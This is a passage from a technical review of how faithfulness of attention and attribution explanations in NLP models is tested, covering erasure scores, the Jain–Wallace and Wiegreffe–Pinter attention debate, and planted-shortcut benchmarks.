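The two scores can also disagree. Suppose the same classifier reads another review, in which "good" has an attention weight of 0.65 and a value of 1, "dull" has 0.3 and −1, and "masterpiece" has 0.05 and 3. The output is 0.5, which gives "positive" a probability of 0.62.

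| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.23 | −0.11 |
| "masterpiece" | 0.03 | −0.33 |

The classifier is much more confident when given only "masterpiece" than when given the whole review, but the word has so little weight that removing it hardly changes the output. "Masterpiece" therefore scores better than "good" on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness.

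Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two scores can reverse each other's rankings in this way. They show the same for a third measure, infidelity, which compares the output changes predicted from an explanation with the actual changes. They conclude that the choice of score is not neutral, and that developers and auditors have to justify it by the explanation's purpose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, cites evidence that popular faithfulness scores correlate only weakly. It recommends using several scores and reporting where their results differ.

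Sufficiency is arguably more useful than comprehensiveness for finding shortcuts, because a shortcut is dangerous in that it can produce the prediction without the real evidence. Deleting the premise from a natural language inference example is already a sufficiency test, with the hypothesis as the rationale. Comprehensiveness can miss a shortcut when the real evidence leads to the same answer, since removing the shortcut may not change the prediction.

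Erasure is still used with large language models. *DMDIntel* (2026) proposes a method for explaining these models and tests it by replacing the highest-scoring tokens with whitespace and measuring how far accuracy and confidence fall.

### Items that count against the prediction

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word supports or opposes a prediction. In the toy classifier, "slow" has an attention weight of 0.1, and a heat map would show it as faintly important. Erasing "slow" raises the output from 0.56 to 0.73, because the word was evidence against "positive".

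Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, built a test for this kind of error. For each input $x$, they take the item $x^*$ to which the explanation gives the largest score, ignoring its sign. They remove or replace that item and measure the drop in the model's confidence in its original prediction, $\hat{y}$:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

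If $\Delta C$ and the explanation's score for $x^*$ have opposite signs, the explanation is wrong about the direction of $x^*$'s effect, which Liu and colleagues call a violation. Attention scores are all positive, so a violation means that the model became more confident after its most heavily weighted item was removed.

The toy classifier commits a violation, since erasing "superb" raises its confidence from 0.64 to 0.78. This may look odd for a word with a positive value. When the weights are renormalised, removing item $i$ changes the output by

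$$c' - c = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(c - v_i)$$

so the output rises whenever the item's value $v_i$ is below the weighted average $c$. "Superb" has a value of 0.1 against an average of 0.56, and most of the weight it gives up goes to "Gazette". Without renormalising, removing "superb" would lower the output to 0.50, and there would be no violation. Whether a word supports a prediction can therefore depend on what "removing" it means. Liu and colleagues average their results over three methods: deleting the item, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask.

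They tested nine explanation methods on eight model architectures and nine datasets, covering six tasks from sentiment analysis to answering questions about images. The models included recurrent and convolutional text classifiers and two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT. Most of the methods produced violations, and those that cannot give negative scores, including raw attention, did worst. Multiplying attention by its gradient greatly reduced the violations and passed the test in some special cases, which is expected if the gradient supplies the missing sign.

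Liu and colleagues also report that existing scores, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, fail to detect violations. This is a little surprising, because $\Delta C$ is the comprehensiveness of a one-word rationale. But they computed comprehensiveness by averaging over removals of the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the items, which probably hides the direction of any single item's effect.

Attention weights have no sign, so they don't show whether a region counts for or against a prediction. This matters because people read a highlighted region as a reason for the prediction. In one of the image tasks, Liu and colleagues found many cases in which removing the 10% of regions with the highest attention weights made the model more confident of its answer. In those cases, it would have been wrong to read the highlighted regions as reasons for the answer.

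### Whether erased inputs are a fair test

The main objection to erasure is that it gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) point out in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that models such as RoBERTa are usually trained on text with 12% or 15% of the tokens masked, while an erasure test may mask up to 100%. Further training on a particular task normally involves no masking and may make the model worse at handling it. A fall in confidence after erasure could therefore mean that the model relied on the removed words, or only that the input was unfamiliar.

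Renormalising partly addresses this by keeping the weighted sum at a normal size, but after many removals the sum may consist mostly of vectors for words such as "the" and "of". Comparing two rankings under the same kind of erasure also helps, since both produce strange inputs, but one ranking could still flip decisions sooner because its inputs are stranger.

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They delete the parts of the examples that an explanation marks as important, then train a new model on what is left. Because the new model has learned from incomplete inputs, it is familiar with them. If the explanation was right, the new model should do worse than one trained after random deletions.

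Madsen and colleagues list several problems with this method. Training the extra models takes a lot of computation. The choice of which words to delete can leak the correct label, presumably because the new model can learn from the pattern of gaps. And if the data contain redundant clues, deleting one of them barely lowers accuracy, so a faithful explanation can look unfaithful. Later work dealt with redundancy by recalculating the importance scores after each round of deletions, but the scores still describe the retrained model rather than the original.

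That last problem is especially serious for shortcuts. Suppose a researcher deleted "Gazette" from every film review and trained a new classifier. The new classifier could learn to use "superb" instead and score almost as well as the old one. The researcher would learn nothing from this about the old classifier, which would still rely on the newspaper's name.

Madsen and colleagues avoid the need for a second model by training the original one to handle missing words. While training RoBERTa on a task, they leave half of each batch of examples intact and mask a random share of the tokens in the other half, anywhere from none to all. They then mask the tokens with the highest importance scores in stages, recalculating the scores each time, and count an explanation as faithful if this lowers the model's performance more than random masking does. At each stage, a statistical test checks whether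 the masked inputs still resemble what the model saw in training, though it can only detect a mismatch, not rule one out. They tried the method on 16 datasets. Because it requires control over how the model is trained, it cannot determine what an existing classifier relies on.

Another approach removes tokens at random. Soft-NS and Soft-NC, two metrics that Zhao and Aletras introduced in 2023, turn each token's importance score into a probability. Soft-NS measures sufficiency by keeping each token with that probability, and Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness by removing each token with that probability. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that an explanation method with larger scores keeps more tokens in the first test and removes more in the second, so it can do better on both without ranking the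 tokens any better.

Suppose one method scores the toy example's three tokens with their attention weights, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another multiplies these by 1.5 to get 0.9, 0.45 and 0.15. The proportions are identical, but the first method keeps one token on average and the second keeps 1.5. Without rescaling, attention weights would do badly here on long texts because they add up to 1, so they would keep only one word on average even from a text of 100 words.

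Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $a$, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\,a} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $s_i$ is the score of token $i$. With $\pi = 0.5$, the second method's scores don't change. The attention weights must be raised to a power of about 0.58, which turns them into 0.74, 0.50 and 0.26. Both methods now keep 1.5 tokens on average. Huang and Chan repeat the comparison over a range of targets.

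They applied this to versions of Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on classification and text generation. Their own explanation method, which combines gradients with attention-based scores, did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. They designed both the evaluation scores and one of the methods being compared, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Their correction makes the comparison fairer, but the inputs are no more familiar to the model because each trial still blanks out whole tokens.

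The newest reply is to train a language model on incomplete inputs from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that learns to restore text in which a random share of the tokens is masked. A mask is therefore a familiar sign to the model that a position holds no information. Next-word prediction does not normally teach a model anything like this.

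They split faithfulness into two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that an explanation's scores predict, within a set tolerance, how an intervention such as masking a token will change the output. Validity means that the model's training covered that kind of intervention.

The toy classifier shows why both conditions matter. Its tokens contributed 0.06, 0.6 and −0.1 to the output. If a researcher sets a weight to zero without renormalising, these contributions predict the change exactly, so they satisfy agreement. If the researcher renormalises, the predictions are badly wrong. For "superb", they predict a fall of 0.06, but the output rises by 0.69. Only the renormalised erasure is valid, because the attention weights always added up to 1 in training, so the contributions agreed exactly with an invalid test.

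Guide Labs, the company that built Steerling-8B, gives a good argument that masking is a valid intervention on its model, but less evidence that the model's scores for input tokens agree with the effects of masking them. The four interpretability metrics in its paper concern the human-readable concepts built into the model, not these scores. Guide Labs computes the scores by gradually blending each token's vector with the vector for a mask. Training includes tokens and masks, but not the blends between them.

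## Testing attention by changing the weights

Another way to test attention is to keep the input the same and change the weights. If a model's attention weights explain its prediction, giving the same words very different weights should produce a different prediction. Jain and Wallace tried this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) and found that the prediction often stayed the same. Later that year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed what this result shows.

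### What faithful weights should do

Jain and Wallace assume that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. They also assume that different weights should change the prediction, and that any weights that leave it unchanged are an equally plausible explanation of it. In their example, a model's attention highlighted the word "waste" in a negative film review. They found other weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the model's output was still 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible.

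Their datasets covered film reviews (single sentences from SST and IMDB reviews), news topics, tweets about drug reactions, hospital discharge summaries, question answering and SNLI. The main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, with one attention layer on top. For comparison, they trained an "averaging" model, which processes each word separately before attention combines them.

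### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The first, the gradient, measures how fast the output changes as the word's input is scaled up or down, with the attention weights held fixed. (Serrano and Smith used gradients with respect to the attention weights instead.) The second, leave-one-out, removes the word from the text and measures how much the class probabilities change.

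They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. If $C$ pairs of words are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then, for $n$ words without ties,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings. The toy film-review classifier gives these scores:

| Token | Attention weight | Gradient (size of weight × value) | Leave-one-out (change in probability) |
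|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| "Gazette" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| "slow" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Attention and the gradient agree on only one of the three pairs, so $\tau$ is −0.33. Attention and leave-one-out agree on two, so $\tau$ is 0.33. The gradient and leave-one-out also have a $\tau$ of only 0.33, although both rank "Gazette" first.

Jain and Wallace's averages for real models include the following, with ranges where the classes differed.

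| Dataset | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging model | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| CNN (question answering) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

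Agreement is weak for the LSTM and much better for the averaging model. Jain and Wallace suspect that this is because the LSTM's encoder mixes words together. Some of the averaging model's advantage is built into the gradient measure, because with the attention weights held fixed, a word's gradient in that model is its attention weight multiplied by another number. But attention also agreed better with leave-one-out in the averaging model than in the LSTM, by about 0.375 on average, and leave-one-out does not hold the weights fixed.

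A long review contains many words that hardly matter, and their more or less arbitrary ranking could lower $\tau$. Jain and Wallace reply that this noise should lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much. On every dataset except SNLI, gradients agreed with leave-one-out better than attention did, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace concede that attention might still agree with the other measures on the few most important words.

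### Different weights, same prediction

To test their other assumption, Jain and Wallace took a trained model, kept the encoder's vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times for each text. For the review with "waste", the median change in the output was 0.006. The output changed little for many texts, even when one word had started with a large weight. The main exception was the diabetes task, where shuffling changed the output a lot for patients whom the model classed as diabetic. Jain and Wallace think that a few decisive words identify those cases.

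Shuffling the weights does matter in the toy classifier, because the words' values, 0.1, 2 and −1, are far apart. Assigning the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three words in the five other possible orders changes the probability of "positive" by a median of 0.13 and flips the decision in two cases. If an encoder had mixed the words until their values were 0.5, 0.56 and 0.6, the output would stay between 0.5 and 0.6 whatever the weights, because it is a weighted average. According to the review by Bibal and colleagues, a 2020 study by Tutek and Šnajder found something similar in LSTMs, where all the input words had roughly the same influence on the prediction.

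Jain and Wallace also searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. For a single set of new weights $\tilde\alpha$, the problem is

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JS}(\tilde\alpha,\hat\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\sum_y\left|\hat y_y(\tilde\alpha)-\hat y_y(\hat\alpha)\right|\le\epsilon$$

Here $\hat\alpha$ is the original set of weights, JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, now between two sets of weights, and $\hat y_y$ is the predicted probability of class $y$. Half the sum on the right is the total variation distance (TVD), which for two classes equals the absolute change in either probability. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering.

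Such weights are easy to find for the toy classifier. If "superb" has a weight of 0.10, "Gazette" 0.483 and "slow" 0.417, the output is 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.483 × 2 − 0.417 × 1 = 0.56, as before. "Superb" goes from the largest weight to the smallest, and the extra weight on "Gazette" cancels the extra weight on "slow".

These are not the only weights that work. The three weights have to satisfy just two equations, one for their total and one for the output:

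$$\alpha_{\text{superb}}+\alpha_{\text{Gazette}}+\alpha_{\text{slow}}=1,\qquad 0.1\,\alpha_{\text{superb}}+2\,\alpha_{\text{Gazette}}-\alpha_{\text{slow}}=0.56$$

"Superb" can therefore have any weight from 0 to about 0.76, as long as the other two weights change to compensate. Jain and Wallace's two-class models work the same way, because the layer after attention reduces each word's vector to a single number before the model computes the final probability. The average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so its 179 weights have to satisfy only two equations.

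Unsurprisingly, then, Jain and Wallace found that many texts had alternative weights whose divergence from the originals was near the maximum of 0.69. Such weights were only slightly harder to find when one word had a large original weight. Positive diabetes cases were again the exception.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing and directed their reply at the altered weights. Their main objection is that the model computes attention weights from the text, using parameters it learned together with the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any single trained model would produce all the replacements. They acknowledge that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce those weights.

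In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject the demand that an explanation be unique. They hold that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so finding another does not make the first one false. They add that a two-class model with 179 weights to adjust was always likely to have alternative explanations.

According to slides from a joint talk by Jain and Wiegreffe (2023), *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain answered in a blog post at the time. He accepted that researchers should study the attention layer rather than the heat map, but asked why they then publish heat maps for a handful of examples. He also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which one the model used. That question is hard for Wiegreffe and Pinter to answer, because someone looking for a shortcut needs to know which cause the model used.

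### Four tests of trained attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using the same kind of LSTM on six of the two-class datasets. They first checked whether the task needs attention at all. To do this, they trained a version that gives every word the same weight and compared its F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, and is 1 when perfect) with the ordinary model's.

| Dataset | Learned attention, F1 | Uniform attention, F1 |
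|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia (chronic or acute) | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News (business or world) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

They dropped the last two datasets from their later tests because, they argued, attention can't explain much if the model doesn't need it. This weakens some of Jain and Wallace's evidence, since 20 Newsgroups had the lowest correlations of all. But the uniform model is a separate network. Its success shows that a network can do the task without learned attention, though the ordinary network may still depend on it.

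Wiegreffe and Pinter next measured how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it, by training the same model eight times from different random starting points. On SST, the attention weights came out much the same each time. On negative diabetes cases they varied a lot, which makes Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights for those cases look less remarkable. Although the predictions hardly changed, this variation doesn't show that the weights are unfaithful. Two separately trained networks may rely on different words, and each set of weights could be faithful to its own network.

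For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. They kept the weights fixed while the simpler network learned the task. If the LSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should not have helped this network.

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes, F1 | Anaemia, F1 | SST, F1 | IMDB, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
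| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarially trained LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's attention weights worked better in the simpler network than the weights that network learned itself, though the margin on SST is tiny. The LSTM's weights evidently contain information about which words are useful for the task, but this is a weaker property than faithfulness. Weights that identify useful words can help one network even if the network that produced them relied on something else. The weights might also help by encoding the label in their pattern.

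The last row comes from the fourth test, which answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's own objection about free-standing weights. They trained a whole new LSTM to copy the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. For each text, its loss was

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The subscripts $a$ and $b$ stand for the adversarial model and the original (base) model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on changing the attention, and raising it far enough gave the results in the last column.

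| Dataset | Original F1 | JS divergence and F1, moderate change | JS divergence and F1, largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.409, 0.775 | 0.693, 0.643 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.481, 0.942 | 0.693, 0.872 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.514, 0.823 | 0.653, 0.811 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.405, 0.906 | 0.691, 0.885–0.888 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained models can have quite different attention and make nearly the same predictions, but that Jain and Wallace's method considerably exaggerated how easy this is. They also point out that the adversarial weights were usually poor guides for the simpler network. (Anaemia was the exception, partly because the adversarial weights there were closer to the originals.)

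The results in "Attention is not not Explanation" support Jain and Wallace more than its title suggests. On IMDB, training can move a model's attention almost as far as is mathematically possible while lowering F1 by less than two points. On the diabetes dataset, the same change lowers F1 by 13 points. The diabetes results fit the idea that attention is harder to manipulate when a few words decide the answer.

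### Whether a second set of weights refutes the first

Neither experiment found two competing explanations of the same working model. Jain and Wallace kept the encoder and output layer fixed but inserted attention weights that the model would not have computed. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary computes its own weights but has a different encoder, so its attention may accurately describe a different way of reaching the same answer.

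Even in a single model, finding alternative weights that give the same output does little to show whether the original weights were misleading. An earlier variant of the toy classifier had the values 1, 0.2 and −1 with the usual weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so "superb" drove the prediction. The weights 0.45, 0.55 and 0 also give this variant an output of 0.56, but "Gazette" gets the most weight. Alternatives therefore exist both for the classifier whose attention is misleading and for the one whose attention is roughly right, so finding them cannot distinguish the two.

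Shuffling the attention weights is more informative than running a targeted search for one alternative set that gives the same prediction. The search shows only that the model could have reached the answer in another way. If almost any weights give the same prediction, the prediction did not depend on how the model distributed its attention, and a heat map of the weights can't explain much.

The demand for uniqueness also confuses incomplete explanations with contradictory ones. Faithfulness rules out contradictory explanations but allows more than one partial explanation. For example, a review may contain both "superb" and "wonderful", either of which would have been enough for a positive prediction. Two explanations that each cite one of those words can both be correct, though incomplete. Jain and Wallace say that a model should highlight both words in this case, but they accept that someone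 else might settle for one. By contrast, the claims that "Gazette" decided the prediction and that it had no effect cannot both be true of the same model.

### Whether gradients are the right standard

Low correlation with gradients means attention and gradients measure different things, but it doesn't show which is closer to the truth. Jain and Wallace say they don't treat gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth. They also hold the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, so the gradients miss any influence a word has through changing those weights. They did this deliberately to measure how the output responds to a word at the level of attention shown in the heat map.

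Bibal and colleagues report a 2021 study by Neely and colleagues that compared attention with five other explanation methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, on an LSTM and a small transformer. The methods agreed only slightly with one another. Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement should not be a criterion for judging explanations, contrary to a view shared by Jain and Wallace and by Wiegreffe and Pinter.

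Jain and Wallace's results are still some evidence against attention, because in their LSTMs the gradient and leave-one-out measures usually agreed with each other better than either did with attention. Attention may be the least faithful of the three, or the other two may share a bias, for instance because both measure how the output responds to changing one word at a time. To decide between these explanations, an experimenter needs a model whose predictions are known to depend on particular features of the input.

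### Facts and definitions

Part of the dispute is over what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter cite definitions that only require an explanation to be plausible, like the reasons people give for their own past actions. By that standard, the existence of alternative weights doesn't rule out attention as an explanation. Jain and Wallace meant a faithful explanation, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that looking for alternative weights makes sense under this stricter definition.

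The factual disagreement is narrower. Both pairs found alternative attention weights that preserve the prediction, but they disagreed about how common these are in models that have actually learned them. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) say that the alternatives are not necessarily as common as others had claimed, and that researchers should test attention separately for each task. By the time of their joint talk, lead authors Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under conditions that depend on the dataset and the model.

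Whether attention explains a prediction seems to depend partly on the task. According to Bibal and colleagues' summary, Vashishth and others (2019) argued that attention over a single text only controls how much of each word gets through and does not explain the prediction. In tasks with two texts, such as translation or natural language inference, changing the learned weights seriously harmed performance. Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed a consistent result in Jain and Wallace's own experiments, where shuffling the weights had much more effect on the CNN questions.

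Others agreed with Wiegreffe and Pinter about the altered weights but not about the conclusion. According to Bibal and colleagues, a 2021 paper by Ju and others argues that manipulating a model's weights is meaningless because the result no longer counts as a trained model. Grimsley and others (2020) argued more generally that attention weights alone cannot causally explain what a model does, because the attention layer's effect can't be isolated from the rest of the network. If they are right, the objection to Jain and Wallace's experiment also applies to inferring causes from an attention heat map.

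Recent papers still hold both views. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) repeats the objection that changing weights without retraining produces a model unlike any valid trained one. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) takes Jain and Wallace's results as a reason to intervene on the model, because looking at an attention pattern cannot show whether the pattern matters. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* relies on Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that attention can be one explanation among several for its statute prediction system.

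### A study with people

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked whether heat maps help people, assuming the maps are faithful. They divided 180 participants from a psychology pool into nine groups and showed them bird photographs with the predictions of VGG-16, an image classifier. Five groups also saw heat maps, three saw other kinds of explanation, such as how the image would have to change to change the model's answer, and one saw no explanation. The participants then judged which images the model would classify correctly.

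People who saw heat maps did not do significantly better than people who saw no explanation. Two of the other kinds of explanation did significantly better than the heat maps. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 for usefulness, and the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

These results are evidence that highlighting regions of an image may do little to help non-experts anticipate a classifier's mistakes, a problem that would remain even if the heat map were perfectly faithful. They cannot show whether attention is faithful, because Akula and Zhu assumed faithfulness from the start. The results also don't concern attention weights, since VGG-16 has no attention layer and the "attention maps" came from other attribution methods, such as Grad-CAM and LIME.

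## Testing explanations on shortcuts planted in the data

Erasing items and changing attention weights both test an explanation without independent knowledge of what the model used. An experimenter can get that knowledge by planting a shortcut, a feature added to the training data that determines the label. If the trained model relies on this feature, a faithful explanation has to identify it.

A developer who does not know which words a model relies on has no good way to choose between attribution methods that disagree. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, give the example of a film-review sentence classified by BERT. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and a fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model had tied certain names to a label could not tell from these scores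 whether it had.

### Planting a shortcut and checking that the model uses it

Bastings and colleagues start with a real dataset that has two labels. They copy some of the examples, insert made-up tokens such as "#0" and "#1" at random positions, and give each copy the label that the tokens prescribe, whatever the text says. Adding the copies to the originals makes the dataset 20% larger. The made-up tokens occur nowhere in the original data, so no example contradicts the shortcut. They planted three kinds:

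| Planted shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1. |
| Token in context | "#0" or "#1" sets the label, but only if a third special token is also in the text. |
| Ordered pair | Both "#0" and "#1" are in the text, and whichever comes first sets the label. |

The two-token shortcuts imitate natural ones such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where the "3" alone means nothing. For these, Bastings and colleagues also put one of the tokens into some of the original examples without changing the label, so the model could not treat a single strange token as a sign of a synthetic example.

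They then train two copies of the same model, one on the mixed data and one on the original data, and test both on examples that all contain the shortcut. The copy trained on the mixed data should score close to 100%. The other should score about 50%, because the rest of the text no longer predicts the label. If both do, the copy trained on the mixed data must be using the planted tokens.

Both conditions held for an LSTM and for BERT on all nine combinations of three datasets and three shortcuts. The models trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7%, compared with 50% for those trained on the original data. On ordinary test data, planting the shortcuts lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points or less on average, so a developer looking only at that score would not have noticed the shortcuts.

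A model could still rely partly on the real words of a review when they agree with the planted label. To check this, Bastings and colleagues also tried test sets in which the tokens always contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar.

### Which methods find the planted tokens

The main measure is precision. If the shortcut has $k$ tokens, precision is the share of them that appear among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, averaged over the test set $D$:

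$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\,\text{top}_k(x)\cap \text{planted}(x)\,|}{k}$$

A second measure, the mean rank, is how far down the ranking a reader must go to find all the planted tokens. If a method ranks two planted tokens first and seventh, its precision on that text is 0.5 and its rank is 7.

Bastings and colleagues tested four families of attribution methods. Each word enters the model as a vector, and the gradient measures how fast the output changes with each entry of that vector. The gradient norm scores a word by taking the square root of the sum of its squared gradient values. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient value by the corresponding entry and adds up the products. Integrated Gradients is similar but averages the gradient over a series of inputs between a blank one and the real one. LIME hides random subsets of words, records the model's predictions,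 and fits a linear model to them, using its coefficients as the scores.

The datasets were SST2 (film-review sentences of about 20 tokens), IMDB (reviews about ten times as long) and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The ranges below cover all three. The Integrated Gradients ranges are for 1,000 steps, with the blank input that generally worked best for BERT and an all-zero input for the LSTM. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text.

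| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.79–0.95 | 0.70–0.99 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.47–0.71 |
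| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

A random ranking scores 0.10 or less. The gradient norm is the best method for BERT but the worst for the LSTM on the two-token shortcuts, where its precision is near 0.5. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged.

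Success on the simplest shortcut also doesn't reliably predict success on the others. Gradient times input found the single token in the LSTM every time, but on IMDB its precision fell to 0.35 when the shortcut worked only if a second token was also present. A reader would have had to check 212 tokens on average to find both.

Small choices within a method matter as much as the choice of method. Averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking their norm lowered precision for BERT from nearly 1 to between 0.34 and 0.46. Positive and negative entries can cancel in an average. Suppose the gradient for a planted token has the entries 0.8, −0.7 and −0.1, and the gradient for an unimportant word has 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The averages are 0 and 0.1, which rank the unimportant word first, whereas the norms, 1.07 and 0.17, rank the planted token first. Multiplying the gradient by the input and summing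 the products can cause the same cancellation. Bastings and colleagues think averaging explains why another team found planted tokens in SST2 only 12–13% of the time.

All these results come from a single training run of each model, so small differences between methods may not be meaningful. A gap as large as the one between 0.99 and 0.41 is much less likely to be due to chance variation between runs.

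Bastings and colleagues did not score attention weights, although their LSTM had an attention layer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested attention this way in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. They modified datasets so that they knew which features mattered, then checked saliency maps (heat maps over an image), rationales and attention. They found deficiencies and recommended testing new attribution methods against a known answer before deployment. Most of their work was on images, but according to Bastings and colleagues, one experiment examined whether attention highlighted words known to correlate with the label. Planted shortcuts have therefore produced much less direct evidence on attention than on gradients.

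### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for, but a developer inspecting a new model usually does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied that situation with images in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognise ten breeds of dog. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. For example, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

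To check whether a model used the signal, they added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the model switched to the signal's class. They called a model "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

They tested three kinds of explanation: TCAV, influence functions, and attribution maps from four gradient-based methods. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on the model's loss for a given test image.

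They measured the visual similarity of pairs of attribution maps on a scale where identical maps score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. They treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The ranges for the tag cover all four methods.

| Maps compared | Bone age | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on a tagged image, and an ideal map that highlights only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
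| Normal model on a tagged image, and the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Spurious and normal models on an image without the tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight a tag that the model relies on, but they also highlight a tag that the model ignores. With the plain gradient on dogs, the normal model's map was even closer to the ideal map than the spurious model's was (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it. For the blurred background, the similarity to the ideal map was never above 0.35, even though Adebayo and colleagues knew where the blur was.

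The last row covers the user who has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal the shortcut in this case. Their results are less clear than that, because for three of the four methods the two models' maps were only weakly similar. But a user could not learn from this difference that a hospital tag had caused it, and would usually have no normal model for comparison.

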